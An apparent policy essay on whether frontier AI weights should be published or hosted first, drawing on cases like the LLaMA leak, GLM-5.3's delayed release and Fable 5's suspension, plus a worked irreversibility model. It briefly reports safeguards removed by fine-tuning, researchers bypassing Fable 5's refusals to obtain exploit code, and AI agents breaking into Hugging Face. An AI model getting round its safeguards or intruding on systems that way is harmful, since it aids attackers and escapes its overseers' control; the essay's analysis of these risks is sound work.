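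Deleting the original download stops people from getting the model from that page, but anyone who already has the file can upload it elsewhere. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and sharing any one of them can start the spread again. Many people also upload altered versions. Tse and colleagues note that these versions don't reliably carry over the original restrictions on use, so the next person may never see them.

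### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company worried that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it couldn't withdraw a version it had already published. By August, two graduate students had published their own replica of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the original gave very little protection after that.

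Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave its weights only to approved researchers, for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but programmers were soon running the model on laptops. Approving each recipient had given Meta much less control than hosting the model would have, because every approved researcher held a complete copy that they could leak. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

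OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. The document it published with the models acknowledged that attackers could retrain them to cause harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model was less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, the retrained model was at most slightly ahead of other open models.

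This was the right kind of test, because it measured what other people could turn the weights into. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and its researchers could try only the methods they knew in 2025, while attackers can try any later method on the same weights.

### Whether safeguards survive modification

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from hosted ones. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them, so the report's main concern is highly motivated attackers. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model for everyone else to download. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on harmless, commonly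 used data weakened its refusals.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that a small amount of further training could undo the techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. It called the whole field immature. In 2026, AISI reported that the safeguards on recent open models had hardly impeded its tests.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological hazards before training a model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this made the model over ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as post-training safeguards did. Models treated with machine unlearning relearned the material much sooner.

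A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, as Tse and colleagues point out. Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking, since much of what an attacker needs to know about software is ordinary programming knowledge that a coding model would be useless without. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available safeguards into five stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model after release, and only the first two stages change what is in the weights.

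### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai introduced its model GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The model had turned out better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). Selected security partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Concordia is not neutral, since it worked with Z.ai to write the framework by Tse and colleagues.

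The licence also requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a safety review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set amount, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Companies that large are easy to find, but the requirement does not cover private copies of the model.

By October, Anthropic had tested GLM-5.3 and found that it built complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic also found that it could weaken the model's refusals while leaving most of its normal abilities intact. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in open weights being seen as dangerous. But Epoch AI, a research institute that doesn't sell models, used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox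 security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes (*Open-weight models*).

If Z.ai had seen these results in August, it could have extended the delay. By October, it could only publish warnings or a safer successor, and people who wanted the dangerous version would not have to switch.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick (Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*). Citing national security, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including the company's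 foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. New sessions switched to another model, existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from customers' software failed (am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

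The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Kimi's Chinese developer had published the weights of the previous version. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented little misuse of this kind, because an attacker could have used another model. But only Anthropic's side is public, and officials may have feared a wider weakness than the one the researchers found.

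The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)), and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Every user got the filter, whether they wanted it or not. The suspension couldn't recall anything the model had produced in its first three days.

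In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that this needs a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. The objection is partly about process, and that part is fair, because a company can't correct a fault that nobody has described to it. A government that suspects a serious danger may still have good reason to suspend access first and explain within days, because hosted access is easy to restore.

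### Restricting part of a hosted model

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, having rated it the company's first model at "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyberattack capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and plans to expand access later. A law firm can therefore use Astra to draft contracts without also getting a tool for breaking into networks. If a tester misuses the full version, OpenAI can end that tester's access without affecting anyone else.

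A developer can't give users different levels of access to published weights in this way. Everyone who downloads them, from a student to a well-funded criminal group, gets all of the model's capabilities. But Astra's restrictions depend on OpenAI's filters and training, which could fail as Fable 5's did. And if a tester has already used the model to write an attack program, ending their access doesn't remove the program from their computer.

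### Why it can pay to wait

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible step needs a stronger case than a reversible one. They considered whether to develop a natural area. Flooding a valley for a dam, for example, rules out preserving it later, while leaving it alone this year keeps both choices open for next year. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The effect holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

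An example with invented figures shows how this applies to a model. Open weights bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Hosted access brings 7, because fewer people can adapt the model. There is a probability p that the model makes some serious kind of misuse possible in the second period. If the weights are public by then, that period brings a harm of 60 instead of its benefit. If the developer hosts the model first, it discovers the danger in time and ends access, so the second period brings nothing. If there is no danger, it publishes the weights. The expected results are:

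open now = 10 + 10(1 − p) − 60p = 20 − 70p

host first, then choose = 7 + 10(1 − p) + 0 × p = 17 − 10p

Hosting first is better when 17 − 10p is greater than 20 − 70p, which is true when p is above 5%.

| Probability of danger | Open now | Host first, then choose | Host first, then open whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.3 | 16.9 | 16.3 |
| 5% | 16.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 13 | 16 | 10 |
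| 20% | 6 | 15 | 3 |

The last column describes a developer who waits but learns nothing, or ignores what it learns. It always does worse than opening at once, because it gives up 3 in the first period. Without learning, caution could do better only if the developer hosted the model for one period and then shut it down for good. That yields 7, which is better than opening at once only if p is above about 19%. The prospect of learning lowers the threshold to 5%.

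### When waiting prevents less harm

The 5% threshold depends on three assumptions: waiting reveals the danger, the developer ends access in time, and nobody else has published an equivalent model. If any of them fails, the harm happens anyway. Let a be the chance that all three hold. Hosting first is then better when:

p × a > 5%

Suppose there is a 70% chance that waiting reveals the danger, a 90% chance that the developer ends access in time, and a 40% chance that no equivalent model is public. If these chances are independent, a is about 25%, and p must be above about 20% for waiting to be the better choice.

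Testers find only the problems they look for, and a short trial gives them little time to look. Z.ai's partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3. The second assumption fails if the developer notices the problem too late, as OpenAI did with its agent on the Medicare portal.

The third assumption is the hardest to rely on. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It counted an open model as caught up if the closed one wasn't clearly better. Requiring the open model to score higher made the gap six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. For hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

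A leading developer that hosts its model for a year therefore can't expect to keep the same capability from the public for the whole year. It can expect to gain some months, which are useful only if software companies use the hosted model in that time to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent. A developer whose model matches one that is already public gains almost nothing by waiting.

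### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let researchers outside the developer examine a model. Some work on how models reach their answers requires the weights, and AISI's transparency team depends on access to them. Outside researchers can also check the developer's safety claims and repeat an experiment years later on the identical model, whereas a provider may have changed or retired a hosted one.

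Publishing a model's weights also spreads its benefits. A small company can build on a model it could never afford to train, and people can adapt one to a language that large providers neglect. Prices fall too. At advertised rates, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, although Opus 4.6 did better on the test.

Open models also make users less dependent on a single provider. A British company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because a foreign government sent a letter to the company's foreign supplier. The UK's AI minister responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty. The company could have carried on with its own copy of an open model. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. The power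 to withdraw access protects people when the provider or government uses it well, but it can also interrupt a service that thousands of people need.

Open models can also help with defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week. He is probably right about hospitals, but large software companies can move much faster, and their fixes protect their customers too.

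Publishing a model adds little risk if people can already download one that is just as capable. This is a good argument for releasing most open models, which are well behind the leaders. But the comparison has to be with models whose weights are public, because a provider can still withdraw a hosted one. Small additions also accumulate. If each of 20 releases makes attackers 5% more capable than the one before, the total increase is about 165%, even though every developer could truthfully have called its own contribution small.

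Tse and colleagues accept most of these benefits, but they recommend full publication only if even a maliciously altered version of the model would be acceptably safe. They recommend restricted or gradual access for riskier models and no release for the most dangerous. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models so far don't cover open ones, even though nobody can correct those after release.

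### When delay is also irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a rule of avoiding irreversible harm can't settle such choices by itself, because precautions can cause irreversible harm too. If a year's delay keeps an open model from a laboratory that would have used it to develop a treatment, some patients will die before the treatment exists, and publishing the weights later won't help them. A strict precautionary principle would then forbid both the release and the delay.

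One reply is to compare the sizes of the losses. Every lost afternoon is irreversible in a trivial sense, as Sunstein himself recognises, so irreversibility only matters much when the loss is large or hard to replace. The two-period example can include a lasting loss from delay. Call it L. Hosting first is then better if:

p > (3 + L) / 60

If the delay causes patients and others a further loss of 6, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. Irreversible losses on both sides make the estimates matter more, but a choice is still possible. Sunstein similarly proposes accepting a limited loss to keep options open when the possible harm is irreversible, after taking the precaution's downsides into account.

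The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied differently in 2006, by limiting when a strict precautionary principle applies. He argued that it makes sense to guard against the worst outcome when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they give up by being careful. The first two conditions may hold for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The third is doubtful for open weights in general, because many people care a great deal about the research and independence they would give up. It is more likely to hold when a hosted version already provides most of the benefit, or when only one dangerous function is at stake.

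Supporters of open weights also have reason to worry that a temporary delay will become permanent, because a company earns money from hosted access and can always find one more test to run. The company can make it more credible that the delay is temporary by announcing which tests would justify publication and when it will decide, as Z.ai partly did. Once those tests are finished and nobody expects to learn more, waiting no longer has the value that Arrow and Fisher described, and users still lose the difference between 10 and 7 in each further period.
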